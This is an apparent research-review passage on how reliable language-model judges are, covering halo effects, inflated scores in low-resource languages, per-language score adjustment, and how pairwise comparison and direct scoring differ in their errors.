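If a developer asks for all the scores in one call, the earlier scores may influence the later ones because the judge has already written them. Using a separate call for each quality prevents this. In the 2023 study of texts from a writing application, the judge agreed slightly better with people when it scored each quality separately.

Sunkavalli measured how separate calls affect the halo itself, using Portuguese essays that six of the cheaper judges had scored on five competencies in a single call. When the judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 (a correlation, explained below, where 0 means no halo), and the halo fell for five of the six judges. The reduction is large, but Sunkavalli added this test after the planned analysis, so it needs repeating.

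Separate calls didn't remove the halo completely, and the judges in PARIKSHA and in Hu and colleagues' experiment also scored one quality at a time. This is probably because the judge still reads the whole answer in every call, so it can form the same overall impression each time, even without access to its other scores.

Among newer judges, scoring each quality in a separate call rather than all of them in one call seems to make little difference to accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on nine sets of human-rated texts, and compared both sets of results with the same verdicts from Jev, a cheaper classifier. With separate calls, the language-model judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. With one call, they were significantly more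 accurate in three and significantly less accurate in four.

This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, because the study measured accuracy, not halo. A judge could get just as many scores right in one call while making its errors more alike.

Separate calls cost more than a single call, but the increase is smaller than the number of extra requests suggests. In the same study, they cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The extra expense may not be worthwhile for a developer who needs only a total. It is easier to justify when people will act on the separate scores, such as a teacher deciding what a student should practise.

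### Whether similar scores are a mistake

Similar scores may be partly accurate, since a good answer can be good in several ways. The human scores in PARIKSHA support this to some extent, because their scores for separate qualities also have a high correlation, 0.85. In Hindi, people gave GPT-4o 1.95 for language and 2.00 for task quality, close to the judge's 2.00 for both.

Sometimes two qualities are closely related by definition. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the correlation between correctness and overall helpfulness is 0.94. A wrong answer is rarely helpful, so a judge that scored correctness and helpfulness very differently would probably be mistaken.

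Language and content are easier to separate, because language models can write fluently about almost anything. In METAL, GPT-4 struggled to write badly even when prompted to. People gave full marks for linguistic acceptability to 62% of the summaries that were meant to be bad and 65% of the good ones. For task quality, the figures were 43% and 55%. A judge that treats good language as a sign of good content will therefore often misjudge the output of language models.

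The objection that human raters also show halo effects is harder to answer. If human raters score separate qualities too similarly, their scores are a poor standard for judging how similar a model's scores should be.

Sunkavalli's study of essay marking used a statistical model to try to separate halo from real quality. The model predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. If it predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, but a judge gives 160 for each, both scores are 40 points above the prediction. When a judge's scores for different competencies are repeatedly above or below the predictions together, its overall impression of each essay is probably affecting them all. The study measures halo as the correlation between these differences from the predictions.

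Before the adjustment, the correlations between the judges' competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Afterward, they averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. So most of the similarity in the original scores may not have come from the halo effect.

Newer models didn't always show less of it. The figure fell from 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 for Nova Lite to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite.

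When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same qualities as trained human markers, the judges showed less halo than the people did. In an earlier comparison, which used the results above, the judges had seemed to show at least as much halo as the people, but the two groups had marked different essays on different qualities.

| English essay set | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two human markers |
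|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human marker on either set. These results don't support the idea that judges in general show more halo than trained people. They also don't refute PARIKSHA's findings, where the judge was an older model, the answers were in Indian languages and the scores were averages for whole models.

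Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the measure depends so much on how the statistical model is fitted. The human markers' halo figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges. Halo figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same essays, qualities and statistical model.

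## Grammatical errors and generous scores in low-resource languages

In PARIKSHA, native speakers gave GPT-4's 20 answers in Odia an average of 0.30 out of 2 for linguistic acceptability. The language-model judge gave all 20 the full 2 points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the averages were 0 from native speakers and 1.90 from the judge.

A judge can give scores that are too high in a low-resource language for two reasons. It may miss mistakes because it handles the language poorly, or it may score everything in that language more generously than the same content in English. A developer can correct for general generosity by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, but this won't identify the answers whose mistakes the judge missed.

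### Language scores in PARIKSHA

The table gives the average linguistic acceptability score, out of 2, for each language. These averages and the other PARIKSHA figures calculated in this section are this report's own, based on the appendix to Watts and colleagues' paper.

| Language | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odia | 0.48 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Bengali | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| Gujarati | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.48 |
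| Tamil | 1.19 | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| Marathi | 1.08 | 1.47 | 0.39 |
| Malayalam | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| Kannada | 1.35 | 1.51 | 0.16 |
| Punjabi | 1.33 | 1.45 | 0.12 |
| Telugu | 1.38 | 1.47 | 0.09 |
| Hindi | 1.65 | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| All | 1.15 | 1.50 | 0.34 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.01 between the columns.)

The judge gave Odia its lowest average, so it detected some of the poor Odia, but far less than native speakers did. The gap between the judge's scores and people's scores doesn't depend only on how many speakers a language has. Bengali, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, has the second-largest gap, while Punjabi and Telugu have small ones. Hindi's gap is small partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The judge gave Llamavaad 2.00 and people gave it 1.25, but the judge gave another Hindi model, AryaBhatta-GemmaGenZ, 1.55 and people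 gave it 2.00.

These scores are easier to interpret than those for task quality because people and the judge had similar instructions. If anything, the judge's standard for a 2 was stricter, because it included natural rhythm and idiom. The gibberish checkbox can't explain all of GPT-4's low score in Odia, because checking it would also have lowered task quality to 0, and people gave those answers 0.85 for task quality.

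The judge's scores for the acceptability of the language were 0.66 points higher than people's for OpenAI's three models and 0.26 points higher for all the others. In Odia, though, the difference for the other 11 models was 0.62 points. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, got 0.50 from people and 2.00 from the judge.

After reading a few of the answers, Watts and colleagues concluded that the judge was worse than people at detecting grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. This fits the results of METAL, where GPT-4 agreed with people on linguistic acceptability much less in Bengali than in English. But the scores alone can't confirm that the judge missed the mistakes, because a judge that detected them but took no points off would give the same scores.

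### Tests with known errors

A more direct test is to add errors to a text and check whether its score falls. In their 2023 study of texts from a writing application, Hada and colleagues randomly shuffled 10% of the words in each text and had the GPT-4 judge rescore its linguistic acceptability. In every language except Japanese, the score fell most often for summaries. In Chinese and Japanese, it never fell for documents written from a short prompt and rarely fell for continuations of other texts. The Chinese result for continuations is doubtful, though, because the paper's table lists no Chinese continuations in the sample.

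Hada and colleagues suggest that the judge may be less sensitive to errors in Chinese and Japanese, or that the shuffled sentences may still be acceptable because both languages have flexible word order. The second explanation is more plausible for Japanese, which marks a noun's role with a particle after it, than for Chinese, which relies heavily on word order. Native speakers' scores for the shuffled texts would help decide between the explanations, but the study doesn't report any. It classes both languages among the best-resourced in the world, so if the judge did miss the errors, the problem isn't confined to languages with little training text.

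*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on grammatical errors in 30 languages, including Tamil, Nepali and Assamese. Three linguists per language wrote sentences that depended on grammar English lacks. In Fijian, for example, the verb for eating has one form when the sentence names the food and another when it doesn't. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five mid-range models misjudged it, and the other two linguists then checked it. The final set for each language had 50 correct sentences and 50 with an error.

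Burkert and colleagues asked the models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for guessing. The best model reached 0.36, which corresponds to judging about two-thirds of the sentences correctly, and most were close to 0. The models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones.

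The linguists deliberately chose difficult sentences, so the low scores don't show how often models miss ordinary mistakes. But in most languages, the linguists found it easier to write incorrect sentences that models accepted than correct ones that models rejected. A judge with the same tendency to accept errors would give inflated scores for linguistic acceptability.

Each language in M-GATE has its own set of difficult sentences, so the benchmark can't show whether models know less grammar in low-resource languages. MultiBLiMP 1.0, which *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes, is better suited to that question. It covers 101 languages and uses pairs of sentences that differ only in agreement, such as whether a verb matches its subject in number. For each pair, the researchers checked which sentence a model gave a higher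 probability.

The 42 models did well in high-resource languages and much worse in low-resource ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones but had the same sharp drop. The models seem to know less of the grammar of low-resource languages. Generous scoring can't explain the drop, because this test involves no rubric or scale.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Testing whether judges also use a more generous scale in some languages requires keeping the content of the answers the same. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) did this with RewardBench and professional translations of it into 22 languages. RewardBench is a standard set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The main analysis used scores for the worse answers, which were more spread out and less likely to reach the top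 of the scale.

Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B judged the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Four reward models scored the same answers. All eight models gave significantly different average scores in different languages.

Across the four judges and all the questions, answers averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The next-highest average after Hindi was 3.51, for Greek, so leaving out Hindi shrinks the range between languages from 0.51 to 0.31 points. A single judge's scores could vary more between languages. M-Prometheus, the only judge trained specifically for multilingual evaluation, scored the ordinary chat answers 3.75 in Hindi and 2.59 in Italian, the widest range of the four judges on those questions.

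Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues measured the amount of web text by each language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers often use for training. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's share and its average score was −0.81. The relationship was weaker for the judges. One exception was Indonesian, which has much less web text than English but received one of the lowest average scores from the reward models.

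Zhou and colleagues changed the language of the judges' instructions as well as the language of the answers, so differences between the translated prompts may explain part of the shift in the judges' scores. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because reward models receive no instructions and their scores followed the amount of web text more closely than the judges' scores did.

"Lower-resource" is also a relative term here, since Zhou and colleagues class 17 of the 23 languages as high-resource and six as mid-resource. Hindi is the only one that was also in PARIKSHA. Low-resource languages are also scarce in other research on judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* surveyed 33 papers and found only eight in which at least half the languages tested were low-resource. Six of the eight focused mainly on South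 Asia.

### One threshold for every language

A uniform shift doesn't change how answers in the same language rank, but it matters when a developer applies one threshold to every language, for example in a safety filter. To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues set each threshold at the median score and calculated the share of answers above it in each language. The answers had the same content, so the shares should have been equal, but with the reward models they differed by up to 43 percentage points.

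Pairwise accuracy, calculated here from separate scores with ties counted as correct, didn't reveal the problem. It was often above 90%, though the eight evaluators' averages ranged from 80.0% to 90.9%. Even where accuracy was above 95%, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 34 points between languages.

One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, ranked 93% of the safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the better answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. The model scored the better answer higher in both languages, but it gave the worse one −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. The same threshold therefore blocked the worse answer in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

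Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two newer judges on the safety and difficult chat questions.

| Judge | Questions | Highest minus lowest language average | Correlation with share of web text | Difference in share accepted, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Difficult chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 |
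| Qwen3-32B | Difficult chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 |

Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest-scoring languages in all four rows, and English was always among the three lowest. Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may show less of this effect or none.

### Why a less familiar language might score higher

Models generally perform worse in lower-resource languages, so higher scores for them are surprising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator has a less exact standard for good text in an unfamiliar language and is more generous when it is uncertain. They divide a score into four parts:

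score = content + β × uncertainty + language baseline + noise

Content is the score the answer would get if language made no difference, and β is the effect of each unit of uncertainty. The language baseline is a fixed amount that the evaluator adds or subtracts for every answer in a given language. Suppose a Hindi answer has a content score of 3. If uncertainty adds 0.2 and the Hindi baseline adds 0.3, the answer gets 3.5.

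Zhou and colleagues measure uncertainty mainly by how unlikely the text is according to the underlying language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). They add up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer, so less likely tokens add more to the total.

The first of three tests examined whether uncertainty and scores rise together. Across all four reward models, the correlation between a language's average surprise and its average score was 0.81. For individual models, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest correlation wasn't statistically significant.

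Total surprise was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, although the average per token was almost the same (33.97 in Hebrew and 33.52 in English for one model). Nearly all the difference in the total therefore comes from models splitting Hebrew into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is the right measure, since it gives the probability of the whole text. But a reward model that favours longer sequences of tokens could produce the same correlation.

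The per-token figures also look wrong. That model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and random guessing among them would give an average surprise of about 12.

Other measures of uncertainty avoid this problem. For two of the judges, Zhou and colleagues generated five judgments of each answer and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Average scores were higher in languages where the judgments differed more, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. These correlations are better evidence that uncertainty and generous scoring go together, though they don't show that one causes the other.

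In the second test, Zhou and colleagues checked whether uncertainty accounts for the whole difference between languages. They predicted the reward models' scores from surprise alone, then added the language of the answer. Adding language improved the prediction significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and question type. The effect was largest for Skywork-LLaMA-8B on difficult chat, where it raised the share of variation in scores explained from 1.4% to 20.5%.

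The third test compared answers within each language. If uncertainty about a text directly raised its score, the more surprising answers should score higher. On difficult chat, they did so in all 23 languages for one reward model, BTRM-Qwen, but scored lower in all 23 for another, URM-LLaMA. Uncertainty about individual answers therefore can't be the general cause of the shift, and part of the shift seems to come from the language as a whole.

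### Separating generosity from missed errors

Even when the content is the same, missed errors could explain some of the shift in scores. Zhou and colleagues scored the worse answers, so an evaluator that overlooked more of their faults in Hindi would also give them higher scores in Hindi. Pairwise accuracy fell, but it suggests that the evaluators still recognised most of the worse answers. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, for example, ranked 85% of the Hindi safety pairs correctly, compared with 93% of the English ones. Comparing the better answers across languages would be a cleaner test, because they have fewer faults to miss.

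In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge only correct answers. These were reference answers from five tasks, including question answering, mathematics and translation, in a total of 25 languages. The judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or scored it from 1 to 5. Because the versions in different languages had the same content, a reliable judge would give them the same verdict.

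Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3. The averages from their full table, calculated for this report, are 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for scores.

Some of these kappas are low mainly because nearly all the verdicts were the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a kappa of 0.14 on one question-answering dataset, where it accepted 98% of the answers. The kappa formula implies that its verdicts in two different languages still matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was much less consistent on translations. It accepted 54% of them with a kappa of 0.15, which implies that its verdicts matched only about 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

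Judges' verdicts in European languages tended to be closest to their verdicts in English. On mathematics, the kappa between Llama 3.3's English and Telugu verdicts was 0.002. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) used the same measure on six datasets and reported that a judge's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.55.

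These studies measure whether verdicts change with the language, not whether they become more generous. A judge that wrongly rejects different correct answers in different languages would also have a low kappa. Fu and Liu therefore provide evidence that judges are less reliable in low-resource languages, but not evidence for or against the higher scores that Zhou and colleagues found.

A generous scale is unlikely to explain most of the inflation in PARIKSHA's Odia scores. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the judges' average scores differed between languages by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of its range. The PARIKSHA judge's acceptability scores in Odia were 0.83 points too high on a scale from 0 to 2, or about 42% of its range. The comparison is rough because the judges and answers were different, but it suggests that missed errors contributed more.

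The Hindi results support the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues' judges gave Hindi the highest scores, but its acceptability scores were the least inflated in PARIKSHA. However, people had already scored Hindi highly, which left less room for inflation.

### Adjusting scores for each language

Zhou and colleagues corrected the reward models' scores by subtracting the difference between each language's average score and the average over all languages:

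adjusted score = score − (language average − overall average)

Applying this adjustment to the four judges' averages would subtract about 0.35 points from every Hindi score and add about 0.16 to every Italian one. For the reward models, it reduced the difference in acceptance between languages by 60.9% on average, from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues estimated and tested the adjustments on the same answers, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

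The adjustment makes the average score equal in every language, but the scores can still be more spread out in some languages than others. In this experiment, they varied most in English and least in Persian. Evaluators also scored some individual answers differently depending on the language, which accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation. A single adjustment for each language can't correct either problem. The developer also has to know which language an answer is in, which is harder when a text mixes languages.

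The adjustment works only if the answers are equally good in every language. That was true of the translated answers but not of PARIKSHA's, where people scored the Odia answers far below the Hindi ones. Setting the Odia and Hindi averages equal would remove this real difference in quality along with any bias. Here, a developer needs scores from native speakers to work out how much to subtract. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* recommends checking both the judge and the prompting method in each language before using them.

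## What changes when the judge compares two answers

A judge that scores every Hindi answer half a point too high can still rank Hindi answers correctly, because both answers in a pair get the same extra half point. This is the simplest reason comparison can look better than direct scoring, but it explains only part of the difference. Some of the mistakes that raise direct scores also affect comparisons.

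### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality, q, plus a constant amount of generosity, g. The difference between its scores for answers A and B is

(q_A + g) − (q_B + g) = q_A − q_B

The generosity cancels, whatever its size.

When a judge scores answers separately, two answers of unequal quality can both get the top mark, so the scores don't show which is better. This ceiling effect doesn't arise when the judge compares the answers directly, because it can choose B however good A is.

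If a judge inflates every score by the same amount, subtracting one answer's score from another's cancels the inflation. Constant inflation therefore can't explain why pairwise comparison ranked the models in PARIKSHA better than direct scoring did. The upper limit of the scoring scale can explain some of the difference, as can whole-number scores that give unequal answers the same mark.

Real scores also contain errors that vary from answer to answer. If e is the error on a particular answer, the difference between the two scores becomes

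(q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

These errors cancel only if they are equal. Suppose answer A is accurate but brief and deserves a 3. Answer B is detailed and would deserve a 4, but it contains a false statement that should lower its score to 2. A judge that misses the false statement will prefer B. Putting the answers side by side doesn't help if the judge can't identify the statement as false.

Treating comparison as subtracting one score from another is a simplification, because a judge that sees two answers in one prompt need not score them separately. It may use one answer to check the other. If one answer dates a festival to March and the other to October, at least one is wrong, and a judge that read only one of them might not have detected an error. But the judge may also base its choice on a difference unrelated to quality, such as a more confident tone. Comparison can therefore be more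 or less accurate than subtracting separate scores.

### Five perfect scores in Bengali

In Bengali, PARIKSHA's judge gave five models full marks on all 20 answers. The table shows how people and the judge rated those models in both formats.

| Model | Direct score, people | Direct score, judge | Elo, people | Elo, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 5.00 | 1,551 | 1,604 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.05 | 5.00 | 1,444 | 1,538 |
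| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 3.35 | 5.00 | 1,444 | 1,672 |
| GPT-4 | 2.15 | 5.00 | 1,346 | 1,598 |
| SamwaadLLM | 2.05 | 5.00 | 1,247 | 1,688 |

The judge's comparisons did separate the five models. Its ratings span 150 Elo points, about half the 304 points in people's ratings. But the order is mostly wrong. Llama-3 70B and Gemini tie in people's ratings, which leaves nine pairs with a winner, and the judge agreed with people on three of them. One of the three is GPT-4o over GPT-4, where the judge's ratings are only six points apart and each has a margin of error of about 20. (The pair counts and win rates for PARIKSHA in this section are this report's own calculations from the tables that Watts and colleagues published.)

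People and the judge disagree most over GPT-4o and SamwaadLLM, an Indian-language model. Their ratings imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's answer 85% of the time, while the judge would prefer SamwaadLLM's 62% of the time.

The judge inflated some models' direct scores much more than others. Its score for SamwaadLLM was 2.95 points higher than people's, but its score for OdiaGenAI-Bengali, one of the weakest models, was only 0.15 points higher. People found invented or false content in 12 of SamwaadLLM's 20 answers and rated its Bengali 0.85 out of 2. The judge found no fault with any of these answers when scoring them directly. If it also missed those faults when comparing answers, it couldn't count them against SamwaadLLM.

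Comparison still produced a better ranking of all 15 Bengali models than direct scoring did. The same five models took the top five places in people's comparisons and in the judge's, so the judge reversed none of the 50 pairs that match one of these five with one of the other ten. But it got the order within the top five wrong, and that error matters most to a developer choosing between the leading models.

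Part of the improvement came from a change in the human ranking. People ranked GPT-4 and SamwaadLLM ninth and tenth when they scored answers directly, but fourth and fifth when they compared answers, which was much closer to the judge's ranking.

Comparison worked better in two other languages where several models had perfect scores. In Hindi, the judge gave five models perfect scores, and its comparisons ordered eight of the ten pairs as people did. One of the two exceptions was Llama-3 70B and Gemini, which people rated only three Elo points apart. In Gujarati, four models had perfect scores, and the judge agreed with people on four of the six pairs. Comparison can therefore recover an order among models tied at a perfect score, but a developer can't tell from the judge's ratings alone whether that order is right.

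### Choosing a winner when both answers are bad

A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Watts and colleagues found that when people had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, the judge still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

Picking a winner can be reasonable even when both answers contain errors. If one answer gets a single date wrong and the other invents everything, most readers would prefer the first. The guidelines also discouraged people from declaring ties, while the judge could declare one whenever both answers were bad but rarely did.

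Some of the human ties may have occurred only because three raters gave three different verdicts, which would make people look slightly less decisive than they were. But when Watts and colleagues read some of the tied pairs, they found that people set a higher standard for a good answer and noticed hallucinations, while the judge tended to pick a winner even between two gibberish answers.

The judge's Elo ratings are also more spread out than people's because it declares few ties, which pull two models' ratings together. In Punjabi, people's ratings run from 800 to 1,315 and the judge's from 777 to 1,782. GPT-4o ranks first in both, but it leads Llama-2 7B by 515 points in people's ratings and 982 in the judge's. A developer who relies on the judge's ratings may therefore overestimate a model's lead, even if the order is right.

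A single verdict also doesn't show which quality decided it. If PARIKSHA's judge picked a fluent false answer over a clumsy true one, the verdict would look the same as one that favored a better-informed answer. The halo effect visible in separate scores may still influence these verdicts, but it can't be measured from them.

Length also had some influence, but it doesn't explain why the judge and people disagreed. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, the judge chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people favoured longer answers slightly more than the judge did.

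### Changing the style of an answer

The strongest evidence against comparison comes from experiments that change an answer's style but not its content. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more flattering, or wordier and more complex, with instructions to keep the facts and figures unchanged, including any mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. They did the same with direct scores, treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

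| Judge | Flips in comparisons | Flips in direct scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Overall, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of the preferences based on direct scores. Larger models didn't consistently flip less often than small ones. An assertive rewrite flipped 42.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons, the highest rate for any combination of judge and style.

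A flip on MT-Bench isn't necessarily an error, because the questions are open-ended and a clearer or more confident answer may be better. The average flip rate was almost the same for the three styles, between 34.9% and 35.5%, although assertiveness and flattery are very different. This may be because any rewrite by a capable model makes an answer more attractive. A neutral paraphrase would have tested this, but none was included.

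In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used 400 questions with three formatting rules each, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. Software checked which answers did. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of these comparisons. When they scored the same answers separately, they gave both the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases.

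The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and added up the probabilities that the judge gave to A, B and a tie. More of these pairs might have ended as ties under a stricter rule that an answer must win in both orders, but that rule wouldn't make the judge any less sensitive to style.

### Whether steady scores are only coarse scores

The stability of direct scores is an advantage only if the scores still respond to real differences in quality. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would never reverse a verdict and would always call two equally good answers a tie, but it would be useless because its scores wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones.

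A judge can probably detect differences between answers that its whole-number scores don't show. Wang and colleagues looked at pairs from RewardBench where a judge's most probable score was the same for both answers. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs this way and Llama 3.1 8B tied 35%. They then averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. In the tied pairs, this average was higher for the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. A finer scale didn't reduce ties for GPT-4o, which tied 20% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 99.

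Ties also account for much of GPT-4o's higher accuracy when it compares two answers. When it gave a verdict without first writing an explanation, its accuracy was 84.0% with separate whole-number scores and 89.7% when it chose between two answers. With probability-weighted averages, the figures were 88.0% and 90.5%, so the gap fell from 5.7 points to 2.5.

Tripathi and colleagues also describe their direct scores as weighted averages. Two such averages would almost never be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded the scores before counting ties. Rounding would turn some small differences into ties, which may account for part of the 85% to 93%.

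But coarse scores can't explain another of their results. In some pairs, one answer followed all three formatting rules and the other broke at least one. When the style was unchanged, direct scoring and pairwise comparison both identified the better answer well, especially when the other broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in pairwise comparison, most of all when that answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed in direct scoring. A judge that gave every answer the same score couldn't have ranked the better one higher, so the direct scores reflected the broken rules and were little affected by the tone.

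This result applies most clearly to tasks with explicit rules. A judge can count paragraphs and look for keywords without knowledge of the subject, much as it can check an answer against a reference. A question about a village custom has no such rules, so a judge that scores one answer at a time may be able to assess only tone and fluency.

A test on rankings also suggests that stable scores can be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench models with each format, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the comparison ranking. The ranking from direct scores changed less, but it had initially placed GPT-4 in the bottom three, which is implausible among these six models.

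Tripathi and colleagues used only open models as judges because their method needed access to the probabilities behind each verdict. They left out OpenAI's models for that reason, and because the order of the answers strongly affected those models' verdicts. Style may affect newer judges less.

### Search results judged in both formats

Irrelevant features can also affect direct scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on passages that a search engine might return for a query. The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a series of search evaluations, and trained people had rated their relevance from 0 to 3.

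In one experiment, the researchers took passages that both people and the model had rated irrelevant and inserted the query as the first sentence. For the query "do goldfish grow", the passage began with those words but still contained no information about goldfish. One judge, Gemma 3 4B, gave most of these passages the top score, while Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B were fairly resistant. In another experiment, summarising a passage lowered its score, although a different model had judged the meaning to be the same.

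Yu and colleagues didn't repeat these manipulations in comparisons, so their results don't show which format would be affected more. However, they ran both formats on the original passages. For comparisons, they paired passages that people had placed in different relevance categories and asked each judge about every pair in both orders, without allowing ties. The table shows the results for 2019.

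| Judge | Direct scores too high | Direct scores too low | Contradictory verdicts after swapping | Correct when verdicts were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 8% | 44% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 12% | 32% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 10% | 36% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47% | 10% | 45% | 93% |

In direct scoring, the judges rated about half the passages higher than people did, but most of the errors were moderate. Irrelevant passages often received a 1 or a 2 and seldom a 3. When the judges only had to mark each passage relevant or irrelevant, they overrated fewer of them, between 19% and 45% over the two years.

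In comparisons, the verdicts contradicted each other in 24% to 45% of pairs over the two years. The 24% figure, for Llama in 2020, is probably a misprint for 30%, because the shares of right, wrong and contradictory verdicts total 94% in that case and 100% in all the others. Nearly a third of the verdicts were contradictory even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant.

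Yu and colleagues count these contradictions as ties and call them a form of overrating, since the judge treats the worse passage as equal to the better one. But the judge had to choose one passage each time. If it found no difference between them, their position could decide the verdict, which would show indecision rather than overrating.

The judge's confidence didn't reliably show which verdicts were correct. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict, the judge gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders. Checking whether the verdict stayed the same after the swap was much more informative, since verdicts that did were right 85% to 93% of the time. A developer who asked only once per pair, in a random order, would get about 72% to 77% accuracy and couldn't tell which verdicts were reliable.

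Even verdicts that stay the same when the answers switch order may be inconsistent with each other. A judge can prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3 8B and 7.6% for Llama-3 70B, using a public collection of questions with several answers each. Separate scores can't form such a cycle, because numbers always have an order. A Bradley-Terry model will still produce a ranking from cyclical verdicts, but no ranking can agree with all of them.

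Some of the weaknesses of comparison may come from using small judges. On RewardBench, GPT-4o did better at choosing between answers than at scoring them separately, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse for three smaller models. Their best results in each format were 79.3% with separate scores and 74.2% in comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 72.1% and 63.9% for Mistral 7B, and 75.2% and 69.7% for Prometheus-2 7B, which was trained for judging. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge must be fairly capable to make use of a second answer. That explanation fits the results on search passages, where every judge was small, but not those on style, where the 70-billion-parameter models flipped about as often as the 3-billion ones.

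### When the judge can't tell which answer is better

Stronger judges can also do poorly in both formats if the task is hard enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested frontier models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. A pair qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

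The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models were so close to 50% that their results could be due to chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

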